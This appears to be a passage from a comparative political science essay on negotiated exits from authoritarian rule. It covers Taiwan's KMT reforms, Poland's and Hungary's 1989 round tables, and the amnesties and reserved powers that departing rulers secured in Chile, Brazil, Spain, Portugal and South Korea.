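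On the evening of March 21, the day the assembly elected him, Lee met 53 of the students in his office. He promised them the conference, and they went home. He also invited the DPP to take part. The National Affairs Conference met from June 28 to July 4, and its roughly 150 participants mainly discussed whether voters or an electoral college should choose the president, Taiwan Today reported.

Lin had already withdrawn when the students began their sit-in, so they did not help Lee defeat him. Lee needed them for constitutional reform, because the assembly that had elected him was full of elders who could block it. The students gave him a public demand to remove those elders, and the conference let him discuss reform with the opposition outside the bodies his rivals dominated. His position resembles that of the softliners in Przeworski's extrication game who could compete in elections.

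Lee also bargained with his rivals, choosing Hau Pei-tsun, a conservative retired general, as prime minister in May. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-General's Role in Taiwan Sparks Protest* (1990) reported that thousands marched against the appointment on the day of Lee's inauguration. In June the constitutional court ordered the members elected on the mainland to retire by the end of 1991.

Voters elected a new National Assembly in December 1991 and the whole legislature a year later. The KMT won both elections, although the DPP's share of the vote rose from about 24 to 31 percent. Hau resigned early in 1993, and some of Lee's opponents soon left the KMT to form the New Party. In March 1996 Lin ran against Lee in Taiwan's first direct presidential election, with Hau as his running mate. Lee won 54 percent of the vote to Lin's 15. In *Taiwan*, Chin and Rector attribute his victory partly to anger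 at China, which had test-fired missiles to intimidate voters.

### Slater and Wong's theory of conceding from strength

Scholars often expect party officials to cling to power harder than soldiers do, because holding office is their purpose. Slater and Wong (2012) reply that soldiers who accept democracy have to leave government, whereas a party can hold a free election and win it. They argue that a ruling party is most likely to take this risk under three conditions:

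- It is much stronger than its opponents, usually because it has long controlled a capable state and can take credit for economic growth.
- It receives a clear signal that its power has passed its peak. The signal may be a loss of votes, an economic crisis, protest that unites several classes, or pressure from a foreign patron.
- Its top leaders decide that reform is the more durable way to keep power. Most of the party's members need not agree.

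Slater and Wong call the period when the first two conditions hold the "bittersweet spot". An example with invented numbers shows why this period has a beginning and an end. Suppose holding office is worth 100 to a party and losing it is worth nothing. At its peak, the party has a 5 percent chance of losing a free election, and repression reduces the value of office by 3. Repression is then worth 97 and an election 95, so the party represses. Later, the chance of losing is 20 percent and repression reduces the value of office by 25. An election is now worth 80 and repression 75, so the party allows a free election. If it waits until the chance of losing is 80 percent and repression reduces the value of office by 60, an election is worth only 20 and repression 40, so it keeps repressing.

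They developed the theory in a 2022 book, *From Development to Democracy*. Aurel Croissant explains in a 2023 review that the rulers need to be confident both that they will win and that the country will remain stable. Six of the book's twelve Asian cases experimented with democracy. It lasted in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but remained incomplete or broke down in Indonesia, Thailand and Myanmar, where the regimes had been weaker.

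Applying the theory in 2012, Slater and Wong considered Singapore's People's Action Party ideally placed to concede, because it had just suffered a mild electoral setback. They thought Malaysia's ruling party had missed its best chance in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis. They expected China's Communist Party to find it hard to recognize the right moment, because it held no competitive elections that could reveal its popularity. Malaysia's party lost power from a position of weakness in 2018, which fits the theory. Singapore's and China's parties have not conceded.

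Singapore and China, the two holdouts, do not refute Slater and Wong, who claim only to identify what makes a concession more likely. But according to another review of *From Development to Democracy* (2023), the meanings of strength and weakness seem to shift. Singapore's party is too strong to need to concede, while China's was too weak in 1989 and later lacked a warning signal. Croissant similarly asks how anyone knows that Singapore's rulers lack confidence in the country's stability. Unless researchers can measure confidence before a regime decides, the theory can explain both concession and refusal.

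Research on larger numbers of parties gives it some support. In *Autocratic Ruling Parties During Regime Transitions*, Kavasoglu (2020) used data on 161 ruling parties between 1970 and 2015 and found that the organizational features that help a regime last can also help its leaders carry out democratic reforms from above. *Survival Through Strength* (2020), by contrast, argues that strong parties keep authoritarian regimes alive by holding elites together and maintaining local control. Both can be true, because Kavasoglu studies what parties do once a transition is under way, and strong parties may seldom reach that point.

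A party's origins may matter too. According to PoliSciData's summary of a study by Adrián del Río, elite divisions make liberalization more likely, but the effect is weaker where the ruling party grew out of a national liberation or insurgent struggle. Taiwan looks like an exception, because the KMT had fought its way to power on the mainland.

### Strength or pressure

Chiang's decisions did not put the KMT's hold on government at risk, because most national seats were still closed to voters. According to You, the party expected the end of martial law to leave the structure of power intact, since so many other restrictive laws remained. The party was more confident in its legal controls than in voters. Lee took the larger risk by opening every seat to election, and he fits Slater and Wong's argument better than Chiang does.

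The election results only partly support the claim that the KMT chose reform after its dominance began to wane in the early 1980s. The party lost ground in Taipei in 1981, but Taiwan Today described the 1983 legislative elections as a heartening victory for it. The 1985 results were a clearer sign that its dominance was waning.

You concludes that the opposition forced the KMT to consider liberalizing, and that the party had tried to preserve martial law until the DPP was formed. Protest was also growing. Chin and Rector cite a count of 175 social protests in 1983 and 1,172 in 1988, though the second figure partly reflects the freedom to protest after martial law ended. The wider public was cautious. *Reform in Taiwan*, a Christian Science Monitor commentary favorable to Chiang, cited polls in which most people did not want to abolish martial law. The pressure on Chiang therefore came from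 a determined minority, and he could probably have arrested its leaders, as the government had done in 1979.

By 1986 such arrests would have hurt Chiang more abroad. The United States had ended its defense treaty with Taiwan in 1980, and he depended on Congress to keep arms sales going. According to Asia Pacific Forum, Congress passed a resolution supporting Taiwanese democracy in 1985 after Taiwanese living overseas lobbied for it. In August 1986 Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, visited the island and publicly suggested ending martial law and the ban on new parties. The opposition founded the DPP five weeks later.

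Ethnic division gave the KMT another reason to change. Chu argues that by the late 1980s its mainlander leaders could hardly deny the need to share power with the Taiwanese majority, particularly when most countries no longer recognized their claim to govern all of China. Chiang had recruited Taiwanese into the party for years, and shortly after lifting martial law he declared that he was Taiwanese too. This recruitment was one source of the strength that Slater and Wong describe, so their explanation overlaps with the ethnic one. But the same division later weakened the party, and Chu thinks the KMT might have governed much longer if disputes over national identity had not split it.

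Slater and Wong suggest that their theory challenges O'Donnell and Schmitter's claim that every transition begins with important divisions inside the regime. Taiwan is weak evidence for that challenge, because You documents a real conflict between softliners and hardliners before 1986. Taiwan does show that a dominant leader can settle such a conflict without popular allies. Chiang had the authority to restrain the security services by himself. Lee, who succeeded him without that authority, turned to students, the DPP and finally the voters.

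## Poland and Hungary, 1989: reform communists at the round table

When the communist parties of Poland and Hungary opened their regimes in 1989, they expected, like Taiwan's KMT, to keep power or at least a large share of it. Poland's party lost control of the government within months, and Hungary's lost it the following spring.

The Soviet Union had guaranteed communist rule in both countries. Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968, after which the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev claimed a right to intervene wherever communist rule was in danger. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, gradually gave up this claim. Softliners in Warsaw and Budapest could then experiment with reform without provoking an invasion, and hardliners could no longer count on Soviet help.

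### The strikes of 1988

Solidarity began as an independent trade union in the shipyards of Gdańsk in 1980 and grew to about ten million members. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the party leader, declared martial law in December 1981 and banned the union. He still could not repair the economy, because reform meant higher prices, which led workers to demand higher pay. In 1987 the government asked voters to approve its reforms in a referendum that required a majority of the whole electorate, and only a little over 40 percent voted in favor.

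Hayden's *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland* uses Politburo records and interviews with party leaders, most of them conducted in 1999 and 2000, to study what they did next. Strikes broke out in the spring of 1988 and again in August. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the government settled threatened strikes by raising pay, and some workers who threatened to strike in the morning had a 50 percent raise by the end of their shift. On August 26 the interior minister, General Czesław Kiszczak, went on television to propose talks. According to Polish History, Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, offered the union's support for price rises and economic reform if the government made the union legal again.

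Party leaders later played down the strikes. Kiszczak said that only about a thousand people had taken part in August, and Stanisław Ciosek, another of the party's negotiators, said there had been "no physical pressure" to negotiate. In February 1989 Jaruzelski told the leaders of the party's own unions that he had acted because of the growing danger of strikes and the need to play for time, but he told the Czechoslovak party leader that Poland was acting on its own initiative and not under pressure. The first statement is more believable, since he was admitting weakness to people who already accused him of betraying them. The strikes were too small to topple the government, but they showed that it could not hold down wages.

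Wałęsa was also in a weak position. Many workers had ignored the call to strike, and younger militants were challenging his leadership. Jerzy Wiatr, the communist reformer who had discussed local elections with Przeworski in 1986, thought Solidarity's leaders saw the talks as their last chance. Communist softliners had reason to help them, because they expected the younger militants to be harder to deal with.

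Mieczysław Rakowski, who became prime minister in September 1988, first tried to win the opposition's support without legalizing Solidarity. He offered the opposition four ministries, and it refused. Janusz Reykowski, a psychologist who negotiated for the party, recalled that the leadership did not understand the refusal until early 1989. Solidarity could not persuade anyone to accept sacrifices if the public saw it as another satellite of the party, so the softliners needed an ally they did not control.

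### The threat to resign

Most of the party still opposed legalizing Solidarity. Three weeks after Kiszczak first met Wałęsa, Jaruzelski circulated a paper to senior members explaining why it could not return. Alfred Miodowicz, the head of the official unions, then unintentionally helped Wałęsa by debating him on television on November 30 without consulting Jaruzelski. Some 20 million people watched. In a poll afterwards, 63.8 percent thought Wałęsa had won and 1.3 percent thought Miodowicz had. Support for legalizing Solidarity had exceeded opposition by about 12 points in August, and that lead grew to more than 32.

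The party's Central Committee took up Solidarity's legalization in two sessions. At the first, in December, six conservatives left the Politburo, according to Encyklopedia Solidarności. At the second, in January 1989, Jaruzelski, Kiszczak and the defense minister, General Florian Siwicki, threatened to resign. Rakowski heard of the plan and joined them. Kiszczak later described the threat as "a trick" that the three generals had arranged because they expected resistance. Time's *Never Say Never* describes an often bitter session that lasted until three in the morning. The committee gave in and approved a resolution that opened the way to legalization.

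The hardliners probably had a majority but no leaders ready to take over. The men threatening to leave commanded the army and the police, and the hardliners could hardly have returned to repression without them. Jaruzelski's group therefore defeated the hardliners from inside the regime, as Geisel had in Brazil. It still needed Solidarity for the economic program that had made the fight necessary.

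### Magdalenka and the deal on seats

On January 27 Kiszczak and Wałęsa led their delegations at a meeting in Magdalenka, near Warsaw, that lasted almost eleven hours. Ciosek wanted the union to renounce strikes before it became legal, and another party negotiator wanted an agreement on elections first. Wałęsa replied that he could not promise to restrain strikers without an organization to do it. Another Solidarity leader, Władysław Frasyniuk, told the communists that each side was afraid of its own grass roots. Both sides agreed that the government would change the law on unions once they had agreed on the terms of a wider social agreement, and that the round table would set a date for the union's return.

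The formal talks ran from February 6 to April 5. Television cameras recorded the official sessions, but negotiators made the key decisions at Magdalenka, according to Hi-story Lessons' *Fall of communism in Poland*. The party wanted an election it could not lose, with most seats in the Sejm, the lower house, reserved for itself and its allies. It also wanted a strong president, who everyone assumed would be Jaruzelski. Solidarity resisted giving the president so much power. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a young minister, then offered a new upper house, the Senate, chosen in a completely free election.

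The offer surprised Kwaśniewski's own side. The party's spokesman, Jerzy Urban, revealed it to foreign journalists before the Politburo had discussed it, which made it hard to withdraw. Wiatr heard about it by telephone the next morning and predicted a disaster, but Ciosek thought the Senate could do little harm if the party controlled the Sejm. The Sejm would need a two-thirds majority, or 307 of its 460 votes, to override the Senate. The party and its allies would have 299 votes, eight too few. They asked to lower the requirement to three-fifths, or 276 votes, which they could have reached alone, but Solidarity wanted to keep it at two-thirds. Ciosek expected to find the missing votes among Solidarity deputies who belonged to the party.

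The table shows the contests that followed. The seat numbers come from Przystanek Historia's *June elections the swan song of the Polish communism*, and the results from Hayden and from the Institute of National Remembrance's *The elections of 4 June 1989*.

| Contest | Seats | Who could stand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sejm, reserved districts | 264 | The party and its allies | All to the party and its allies |
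| Sejm, national list | 35 | Their leading figures, unopposed | Two elected |
| Sejm, open seats | 161 | Candidates from outside those parties | Solidarity won all 161 |
| Senate | 100 | Anyone | Solidarity won 99 |

Solidarity won all but one of the Sejm seats it could contest and 92 Senate seats in the first round on June 4, and the rest in a run-off two weeks later. The national list had no run-off, so between the rounds the Council of State, with Solidarity's consent, changed the law to let new candidates fill the list's 33 empty seats. The union could have let the list fail, but it needed the round-table agreement to hold.

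### Why the party misjudged the vote

The party misjudged both its support and how the electoral rules would turn votes into seats. Solidarity won about 70 percent of the vote and the party about 25 percent. Jaruzelski explained that the party's leaders were "used to winning the election no matter what". About 30 percent of the people pollsters approached refused to answer, many of them probably Solidarity supporters, and others doubted that their answers would stay secret. Rakowski recalled polls from May in which 14 percent supported the government side and 40 percent Solidarity. The leadership assumed that everyone else would vote for the party. Politburo member Józef Czyrek worried that the party might win by too much and marginalize Solidarity.

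The party also expected to win the Senate seats in about thirty rural provinces. To raise rural turnout, officials had for years let one person vote for a whole family, and they then mistook the high turnout for support. They did not expect the Catholic Church to back Solidarity openly. Solidarity's support was strongest, relative to the party's, in poor rural areas.

Most provinces elected two senators by majority vote, so a side with 70 percent support everywhere would win every seat. Stanisław Gebethner, a constitutional lawyer on the government side, proposed thirteen large constituencies with proportional representation under the d'Hondt method. This method divides each list's vote by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and awards the seats to the largest results. In an eight-seat constituency where Solidarity won 70 percent of the vote and the party 25 percent, the eight largest results would have been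 Solidarity's 70, 35, 23.3, 17.5, 14 and 11.7 and the party's 25 and 12.5, giving Solidarity six seats and the party two. Repeated across the country, this would have given the party about 25 senators instead of none.

Czyrek told Gebethner that the party's provincial secretaries expected to win under majority rule, and that the leadership would trust their instinct. Wiatr and Andrzej Werblan, a former Politburo member, also warned the leadership but did not persuade it. The party then divided its vote by running 186 Senate candidates, while Solidarity ran exactly 100. Poles voted by crossing out the names they rejected. Solidarity used its television time to show voters how to do this, and voters crossed out almost the whole national list.

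Hayden concludes that the softliners wanted a broadened dictatorship and lost it through mistakes. This matches one of Przeworski's two stories about how liberalization becomes a transition. Kaminski (1999), in *How Communism Could Have Been Saved*, argues that both sides would have accepted the single transferable vote, a proportional system in which voters rank candidates. As Hayden describes Kaminski's work, the party would have done much better under this system, and the power-sharing agreement might have survived.

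### The allied parties change sides

After the Senate result, the communists and their allies still held 65 percent of the seats in the Sejm, but the Communist Party did not have a majority by itself. It had reserved only 156 district seats for its own members, and even with the entire national list it would have had 191 of 460. It depended on the Peasant Party and the Democratic Party, which had obeyed it for decades. In March the dissident Jacek Kuroń had pointed out that a majority for the coalition was no longer a majority for the Communist Party, because its partners were "beginning to come to life".

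After the June landslide, members of the communists' two allied parties talked of refusing to support a communist as president or prime minister, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Solidarity Comes to Power*. Solidarity's leaders accepted Jaruzelski's election as president because they worried that hardliners would respond with force if the communists lost everything. Kiszczak became prime minister on August 2 but could not form a government. The two allied parties then joined Solidarity. Together they held at least 255 seats (at least 94 plus Solidarity's 161), more than the 231 needed for a majority.

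Jaruzelski then named Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic intellectual who had negotiated for Solidarity, as prime minister. Kiszczak stayed in the new cabinet as a deputy prime minister until July 1990.

The allied parties behaved like the insiders in Przeworski's first model, who stay loyal until they expect others to win, so it is uncertain whether a different electoral system would have saved the Communist party. An extra 25 senators could not have made up for 94 deputies in the Sejm. They would have helped only by making the defeat look less complete, which might have kept the allies loyal for longer.

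Kennedy (2002) describes critics who thought Solidarity should not have compromised, because the system would have crumbled if the opposition had waited. He answers that these critics seldom consider how much violence might have followed. During the round table talks, leading participants admitted that they did not know how neighboring communist governments would react.

### Hungary's divided party and united opposition

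Hungary's transition had no comparable strikes and no leader as famous as Wałęsa. Magyar (1989), in *Hungary*, complained that Western media had been slow to notice dramatic changes there because the changes did not make a dramatic story. János Kádár had ruled since Soviet troops crushed the revolution of 1956. In May 1988 a party conference removed him and his old guard, which *Út a rendszerváltáshoz* (1990), a Hungarian account of the change of regime, lists as a milestone. His successor, Károly Grósz, wanted economic reform but only limited political change.

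Imre Pozsgay, a member of the Politburo, went much further in a radio interview in January 1989, when he called the events of 1956 a "popular uprising". The party had always called them a counterrevolution, which justified Kádár's rule and the execution of Imre Nagy, the prime minister at the time. Pozsgay's statement undermined the hardliners' case for the regime and made him the best-known reformer in the party. In February the Central Committee accepted that Hungary would have more than one party.

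The party then tried to deal with its opponents separately. Bozóki (2000), in *The Roundtable Talks of 1989*, recounts that speakers at a large demonstration in Budapest on March 15 saw this danger and called on the opposition to unite. Eight organizations formed the Opposition Round Table that month, including the moderate Hungarian Democratic Forum and two more radical groups, the Alliance of Free Democrats and Fidesz, a party of young people. The Christian Democrats joined later. According to the Budapest Business Journal's *30 Years of Freedom*, the communists tried several times to break up the alliance. They failed, and on June 10 they agreed to negotiate with it as a single body.

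The opposition insisted on negotiating with the party rather than the cabinet, because the constitution still named the party as Hungary's leading force. In return, it let organizations close to the party sit at the table as a "Third Side". Bozóki finds that only a tenth of the 573 participants had done anything even moderately oppositional before 1989. Most of the party's delegates called themselves experts, and they generally belonged to a younger and more pragmatic generation than Kádár's. Bozóki considers this generational change one reason for the smooth transition.

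On June 16, about 250,000 people attended the reburial of Nagy and others executed after the revolution. The ceremony, and then opposition victories in by-elections in July, showed the negotiators how much support the regime's opponents had. Poland's communists had also just lost their election, so the Hungarian opposition had less reason to settle for a partly free one. Many in the opposition also believed that Poland's compromise was too risky for them. Solidarity could accept reserved seats because it could later bring crowds into the streets and demand more, but the Hungarian opposition had no organization that could do this.

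### The September agreement and the November referendum

The agreement of September 18 provided for free parliamentary elections with no reserved seats. The main dispute was over the presidency. The opposition at first wanted the new parliament to choose the president, but the communists wanted a direct election before the parliamentary one, while Pozsgay was popular. In August József Antall, who led the Democratic Forum, proposed a compromise in which the people would elect the first president and parliament would elect a largely ceremonial president after that. According to the Budapest Business Journal's *The ‘Four Yeses’ Referendum and the Election of Árpád Göncz*, five opposition groups signed the agreement with the communists. The Free Democrats, Fidesz and a confederation of independent unions did not.

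The two parties that refused argued that a November election would hand Pozsgay the presidency. They did not try to block the rest of the agreement. Instead they collected signatures for a referendum. They needed 100,000 and gathered more than 200,000 in about three weeks. The ballot asked four questions:

- Should the president take office only after parliamentary elections?
- Should the party leave workplaces?
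- Should it account for its property?
- Should its armed militia disband?

Hungary's communist party, which renamed itself the Hungarian Socialist Party in October, quickly gave way on three of the disputed issues. It abolished the militia, withdrew its branches from workplaces and promised to account for its assets, according to *Hungarian Round Table Talks*, an encyclopedia article.

That left the presidency as the only question in real dispute when Hungarians voted on November 26. The proposal to delay the presidential election won by about 6,000 votes out of more than four million. The Democratic Forum had urged its supporters to stay at home, which one of its leaders told the Los Angeles Times (1989) had been "a big mistake". The boycott probably affected the result, since Pozsgay would still have had his direct election if a few thousand more Forum supporters had voted to hold it first,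 as their party's own compromise required.

Nobody can be sure that Pozsgay would have won the presidency, although people on all sides expected it. The Los Angeles Times' *Hungary’s Vote Battle* quotes a Hungarian reporter who said at a press conference that without the delay, "it would be President Poszgay talking to us today". In the free elections of March and April 1990, the Socialists came fourth with about 11 percent of the vote. Antall became prime minister, and the new parliament elected Árpád Göncz, a Free Democrat, as president.

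### What each group of reformers wanted from its allies

Jaruzelski needed people to accept painful economic measures. He told the Czechoslovak leaders that the aim was to "neutralize" Solidarity during a difficult period of one to two years, and that the union would agree not to strike for two years. He also hoped that a deal would persuade Western governments to end economic sanctions and help with Poland's debt. Only an organization that could call strikes could credibly promise not to, so Jaruzelski had good reason to fight his own party over legalizing Solidarity.

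Jaruzelski gave up more in the bargain than he gained. At Magdalenka, Wałęsa refused to guarantee an end to strikes. The public became more willing to accept sacrifices only after Mazowiecki took office, when, as Jaruzelski put it, a "state of national euphoria" made people ready to take risks. The alliance made reform possible, but for a government led by Solidarity.

Hungary's softliners had no union as strong as Solidarity to win over. They expected a competitive election and wanted to enter it as the people who had brought democracy. Pozsgay's statement about 1956 had given him a reputation independent of the party's. The moderates then signed an agreement to hold an early presidential election, which he was likely to win. In Przeworski's extrication game, moderates are tempted to drop the guarantees once softliners have broken with the hardliners. Hungary's Democratic Forum kept its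 side of the bargain, but the parties that had not signed took the issue to the voters, who were not bound by the agreement.

The historian Timothy Garton Ash called these two transitions "refolutions" because they mixed reform from above with revolutionary pressure from below. Hermansson quotes his judgment that Hungary had more of the reform and Poland more of the pressure, and that negotiations between elites connected reform and pressure in both countries. The term fits Poland, where strikes led to talks. It also fits Hungary, where the party opened talks before the opposition could have forced it to, and the crowd at Nagy's reburial and the petition for the referendum then carried the change further. In East Germany and Czechoslovakia, by contrast, round tables met only after the old rulers had fallen.

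### Moscow's part

Soviet policy may explain both transitions so well that the factions in Warsaw and Budapest hardly matter. Hermansson attributes democratization in most of the Eastern European cases to an external cause, the weakening of the Soviet Communist Party. A summary of Elster (1996), in *The roundtable talks and the breakdown of communism*, calls the change under Gorbachev a "primary catalyst" because it removed the threat of outside intervention. When Hayden asked what had made the Polish talks possible, Wiatr named Gorbachev before the removal of hardliners and the situation inside Solidarity.

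Gorbachev's withdrawal of the Soviet guarantee explains better than any domestic change why the Polish and Hungarian regimes both negotiated their way out in 1989. Poland had already had strikes, a mass opposition, and party reformers in 1980 and 1981, but the result was martial law. If the guarantee had remained, hardliners would have had a powerful ally, and softliners would have had to ask Moscow's permission for each concession.

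Yet nobody had clearly announced an end to the guarantee before the Polish talks. In late April 1989, Jaruzelski was still reassuring Gorbachev that the reserved seats and his own presidency would protect socialism in Poland. He needed the seats and the presidency partly so that Gorbachev could defend the Polish reforms against conservatives in Moscow. Przystanek Historia's *Bohaterowie z przypadku Gorbaczow i Jaruzelski* argues that neither man wanted democracy. If so, Soviet policy explains why they risked a limited opening, which then widened because of the June vote and the allied parties' defection.

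East Germany and Czechoslovakia faced the same Soviet policy, but their rulers refused to negotiate until crowds filled the streets that autumn. The policy also does not explain why Poland's communists reserved seats while Hungary's did not, or why Hungary's opposition split over the presidency.

Poland's rulers could still have used force without Soviet help, as they had in 1981. In January 1989 Rakowski told a Catholic priest who acted as a go-between that he was not afraid of a confrontational election. He said the party had the security forces, its own organization and the mass media, but another confrontation would "solve nothing".

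## Amnesties and reserved powers as the price of leaving

Rulers who negotiate their departure give up force before they receive what they were promised. When Poland's communists signed the round table agreement, they still controlled the police and the army. Once their opponents had taken over both, the communists had to rely on those opponents' goodwill or on whatever powers they had kept. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides may want to make a promise that one of them will later have the power, and perhaps a reason, to break.

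Suppose a general values staying in power at 50, a safe retirement at 80 and a trial at 0. He will leave only if he believes the promise of a safe retirement has more than a 62.5 percent chance of being kept, because 0.625 × 80 = 50. If he puts the chance at 50 percent, he will stay, even if the opposition is sincere and both sides would gain from a deal. Departing rulers therefore ask for arrangements their successors would find difficult or dangerous to undo.

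The concessions departing rulers get depend on their strength. In *The Implications of Prior Regime Type for Transition Paths and Consolidation Tasks*, Linz and Stepan expect a departing military to keep fewer reserved powers when it faces a serious threat to its unity or survival, and when democratic parties and organizations are strong.

### How guarantees work

An amnesty protects people directly, but a later parliament can repeal it or a court can reinterpret it. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo (2018) describe further protections that outgoing rulers write into constitutions, including bans on retroactive punishment, appointed seats, military control over budgets and promotions, favorable electoral rules, and a requirement of large majorities for constitutional change.

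In Chile, appointed seats and electoral rules reinforced each other. Patricio Aylwin's coalition won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats in 1989, but nine appointed senators brought the chamber to 47 and left the coalition two short of a majority. Each district elected two senators, and the leading list won both seats only if it had at least twice the vote of the second list. In one Santiago district the coalition won about 62 percent of the vote and the right about 33, so each took one seat. Jaime Guzmán, who helped write the constitution, took the right's seat with 17 percent, while the coalition's Ricardo Lagos lost with 31.

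Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why elected governments keep such constitutions. Politicians who dislike the old rules may not agree on new ones. A government that ignores one protection makes other groups fear for theirs. An open violation gives former rulers and their allies in the army a common signal to act, which raises the risk of a coup. The threat of a coup weakens as the officers who made the bargain retire.

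Apolte (2023), in *To Democratize or not to Democratize?*, models the same fear in an elite that wants to protect its property. The old elite gives up part of its wealth in return for the higher income that a trustworthy government makes possible. If it gives up 20 percent, it needs the return on capital to rise by at least 25 percent to break even, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. It must also expect the new officeholders to respect the rules instead of seizing everything.

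In Apolte's model, the new government has three members, representing the executive, parliament and the courts. They can seize the country's capital only if all three take part, and each would then receive a third of its income. If they are equals who choose at the same time, each assumes that each of the others is as likely to join as not. The chance that both join is then one in four, so the expected gain is a twelfth of the income. If the leader moves first and the other two can follow, they no longer have to guess, and the gain rises to a full third. Democracy must then be worth four times as much to officeholders to deter them from seizing the capital. The old elite should therefore feel safer where courts and parliament are independent of the leader. But independent courts can also put former rulers on trial, a danger the model leaves out.

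### Four packages compared

The packages in Chile, Brazil, Spain and Portugal differed in whom they protected and in who approved them.

| Country | Guarantee | Origin | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Amnesty for crimes from September 1973 to March 1978 | Junta decree, 1978 | Judges narrowed it from the late 1990s |
| Chile | Appointed senators | Constitution of 1980 | Congress abolished them in 2005 |
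| Chile | A tenth of the state copper company's export revenue, for weapons | Law from the military period | Congress repealed it in 2019 |
| Chile | Pinochet's command of the army | Constitution of 1980 | He retired in March 1998 |
| Brazil | Amnesty for political and "connected" crimes from 1961 to 1979 | Congress under military rule, 1979 | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2010 |
| Spain | Amnesty for political offenses and for officials who had repressed them | Elected parliament, 1977 | A 2022 law left it in force |
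| Portugal | Council of the Revolution | Pacts between officers and parties | Parliament abolished it in 1982 |

Chile's rulers wrote the largest package of guarantees, mostly for themselves. Pinochet remained commander of the army and an elected president could not dismiss him, which gave the other guarantees force. In May 1993, when investigators returned to the army's payments to his son, soldiers in combat dress gathered at army headquarters in central Santiago. The military also had a guaranteed share of copper revenue, so Congress could not punish the army by refusing to buy it weapons.

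Brazil's amnesty law pardons political crimes and connected crimes, which it defines as crimes "of any nature" related to political crimes or committed for political motives. It does not mention torturers, but courts have read it as covering the regime's agents. It excluded people already convicted of terrorism, robbery, kidnapping or attacks on individuals, which left out some of the regime's opponents. *Nota Técnica n. 2/2026/PFDC* (2026), a paper by federal prosecutors at the Ministério Público Federal, recounts the bar association's later argument that the amnesty could not count as a fair agreement, because the Congress that passed it included "bionic" senators and because survivors and victims' families were absent from the negotiations.

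In Spain the opposition itself had campaigned for an amnesty to free political prisoners. The law of October 1977 also covered officials and police who had committed crimes while pursuing the regime's opponents. The left voted for it, and Alianza Popular, the party of former Francoist ministers, abstained. Parliament passed the law four months after the first free election and almost a year after the old Cortes had voted to replace itself, so the deputies of 1976 gave way before they had this protection, though they may have expected some.

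Portugal's Council of the Revolution protected the officers who had overthrown the dictatorship. According to Albertus and Menaldo, it advised the president and acted in practice as a constitutional court, and the 1976 constitution prohibited amendments for at least five years. The parties abolished the council in the first constitutional revision.

### Pinochet and Chun lose their protection

Pinochet became a senator for life when he left the army, which gave him immunity in Chile. On October 16, 1998, British police arrested him in London at the request of Baltasar Garzón, a Spanish judge. Britain's highest court ruled that a former head of state could face extradition for torture, but the government released him in March 2000 on grounds of ill health. Chile's Supreme Court removed his immunity that August. He faced charges in several cases and died in December 2006 without a conviction.

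The constitution Pinochet left behind could obstruct Chilean politicians but did not bind a judge in Madrid. Chilean judges then got around the amnesty without repealing it. They reasoned that a disappearance is a kidnapping that continues until someone finds the victim, so it could not have ended before the amnesty's 1978 cutoff.

Chun Doo-hwan had even less protection, because he had relied on his successor, Roh Tae-woo. Roh's successor was the former opposition leader Kim Young-sam, who had merged his party with Roh's in 1990. In July 1995 prosecutors declined to charge Chun and Roh over their seizure of power. That autumn a scandal over Roh's secret political funds brought new protests, and in December parliament passed a special law that allowed a trial. In 1996 a court sentenced Chun to death for mutiny, insurrection and bribery, and gave Roh a long prison term. A higher court reduced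 Chun's sentence to life, and Kim pardoned both men in December 1997. Albertus and Menaldo report that the supreme court also ordered Chun to repay about $200 million in bribes, and that twenty years later he had repaid about a quarter of it.

Kim Dae-jung's campaign promise not to prosecute anyone over Gwangju did not bind Kim Young-sam, who was president when the trials began. Kim Dae-jung, by then president-elect, supported the pardon.

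### Why Poland's promise held for a time

Solidarity's leaders let the communists leave power without purges, and Poland had no law on screening officials for past work with the secret police until 1997. That law required people in senior posts to declare whether they had collaborated, and punished those who lied. A 2006 law extended screening to journalists, academics and others, but the Constitutional Tribunal struck down much of it the next year.

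In *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010), the political scientist Monika Nalepa explains the delay by the secret police's success in recruiting informers within the opposition. Opening the files would have hurt the former communists, but it could also have exposed informers in the opposition, whose leaders did not know how many there were. Suppose opening the files gains a party 10 points of support at the communists' expense but loses it 2 points for each of its own politicians exposed. A party that expects seven informers in its ranks would lose 4 points, so it keeps the files closed, while a newer party that expects only one would gain 8 points and opens them.

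On this account, the promise needed no reserved power to enforce it, because breaking it would have hurt the people who made it. The promise weakened when politicians with less to hide entered parliament. The explanation fits screening better than criminal trials, because courts can try a few leaders without exposing every informer.

### Brazil and Spain in court

Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the amnesty in April 2010. The majority held that judges must interpret it in light of the negotiated transition of 1979, that a 1985 constitutional amendment had reaffirmed it, and that only the legislature could revise it. That November the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the amnesty could not block investigations of grave abuses. It ruled against Brazil again in 2018 over the death of the journalist Vladimir Herzog, and later in a third case.

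Federal prosecutors have tried to work around the Supreme Court's ruling. By February 2026, according to the Ministério Público Federal, they had brought 56 cases against 79 agents of the dictatorship. Courts had closed 18 cases for good, the other 38 were stalled, and 44 of the accused had died. *The Federal Supreme Court’s Last Chance to Align Brazil* (Sampaio, Villas Bôas and colleagues, 2026) found no final conviction in the 53 cases filed between 2012 and 2022. Lower courts had convicted defendants in two of them, but higher courts overturned both verdicts.

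In 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court agreed to consider whether the amnesty covers crimes that continued after 1979. One of the cases, described in Congresso em Foco's *STF analisará se Lei da Anistia vale para o caso Rubens Paiva*, concerns a former congressman who disappeared in military custody in 1971. Justice Flávio Dino voted in February 2026 to exclude continuing crimes such as kidnapping and hiding a body. He argued in *Recurso Extraordinário com Agravo 1.501.674 Pará* that an amnesty for past acts cannot serve as a kind of "credit" for committing future ones. Chile's judges had accepted much the same argument about 25 years earlier. Justice Alexandre de Moraes then asked for more time, and the judgment was still pending in July, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Amnesty or Accountability?* (2026).

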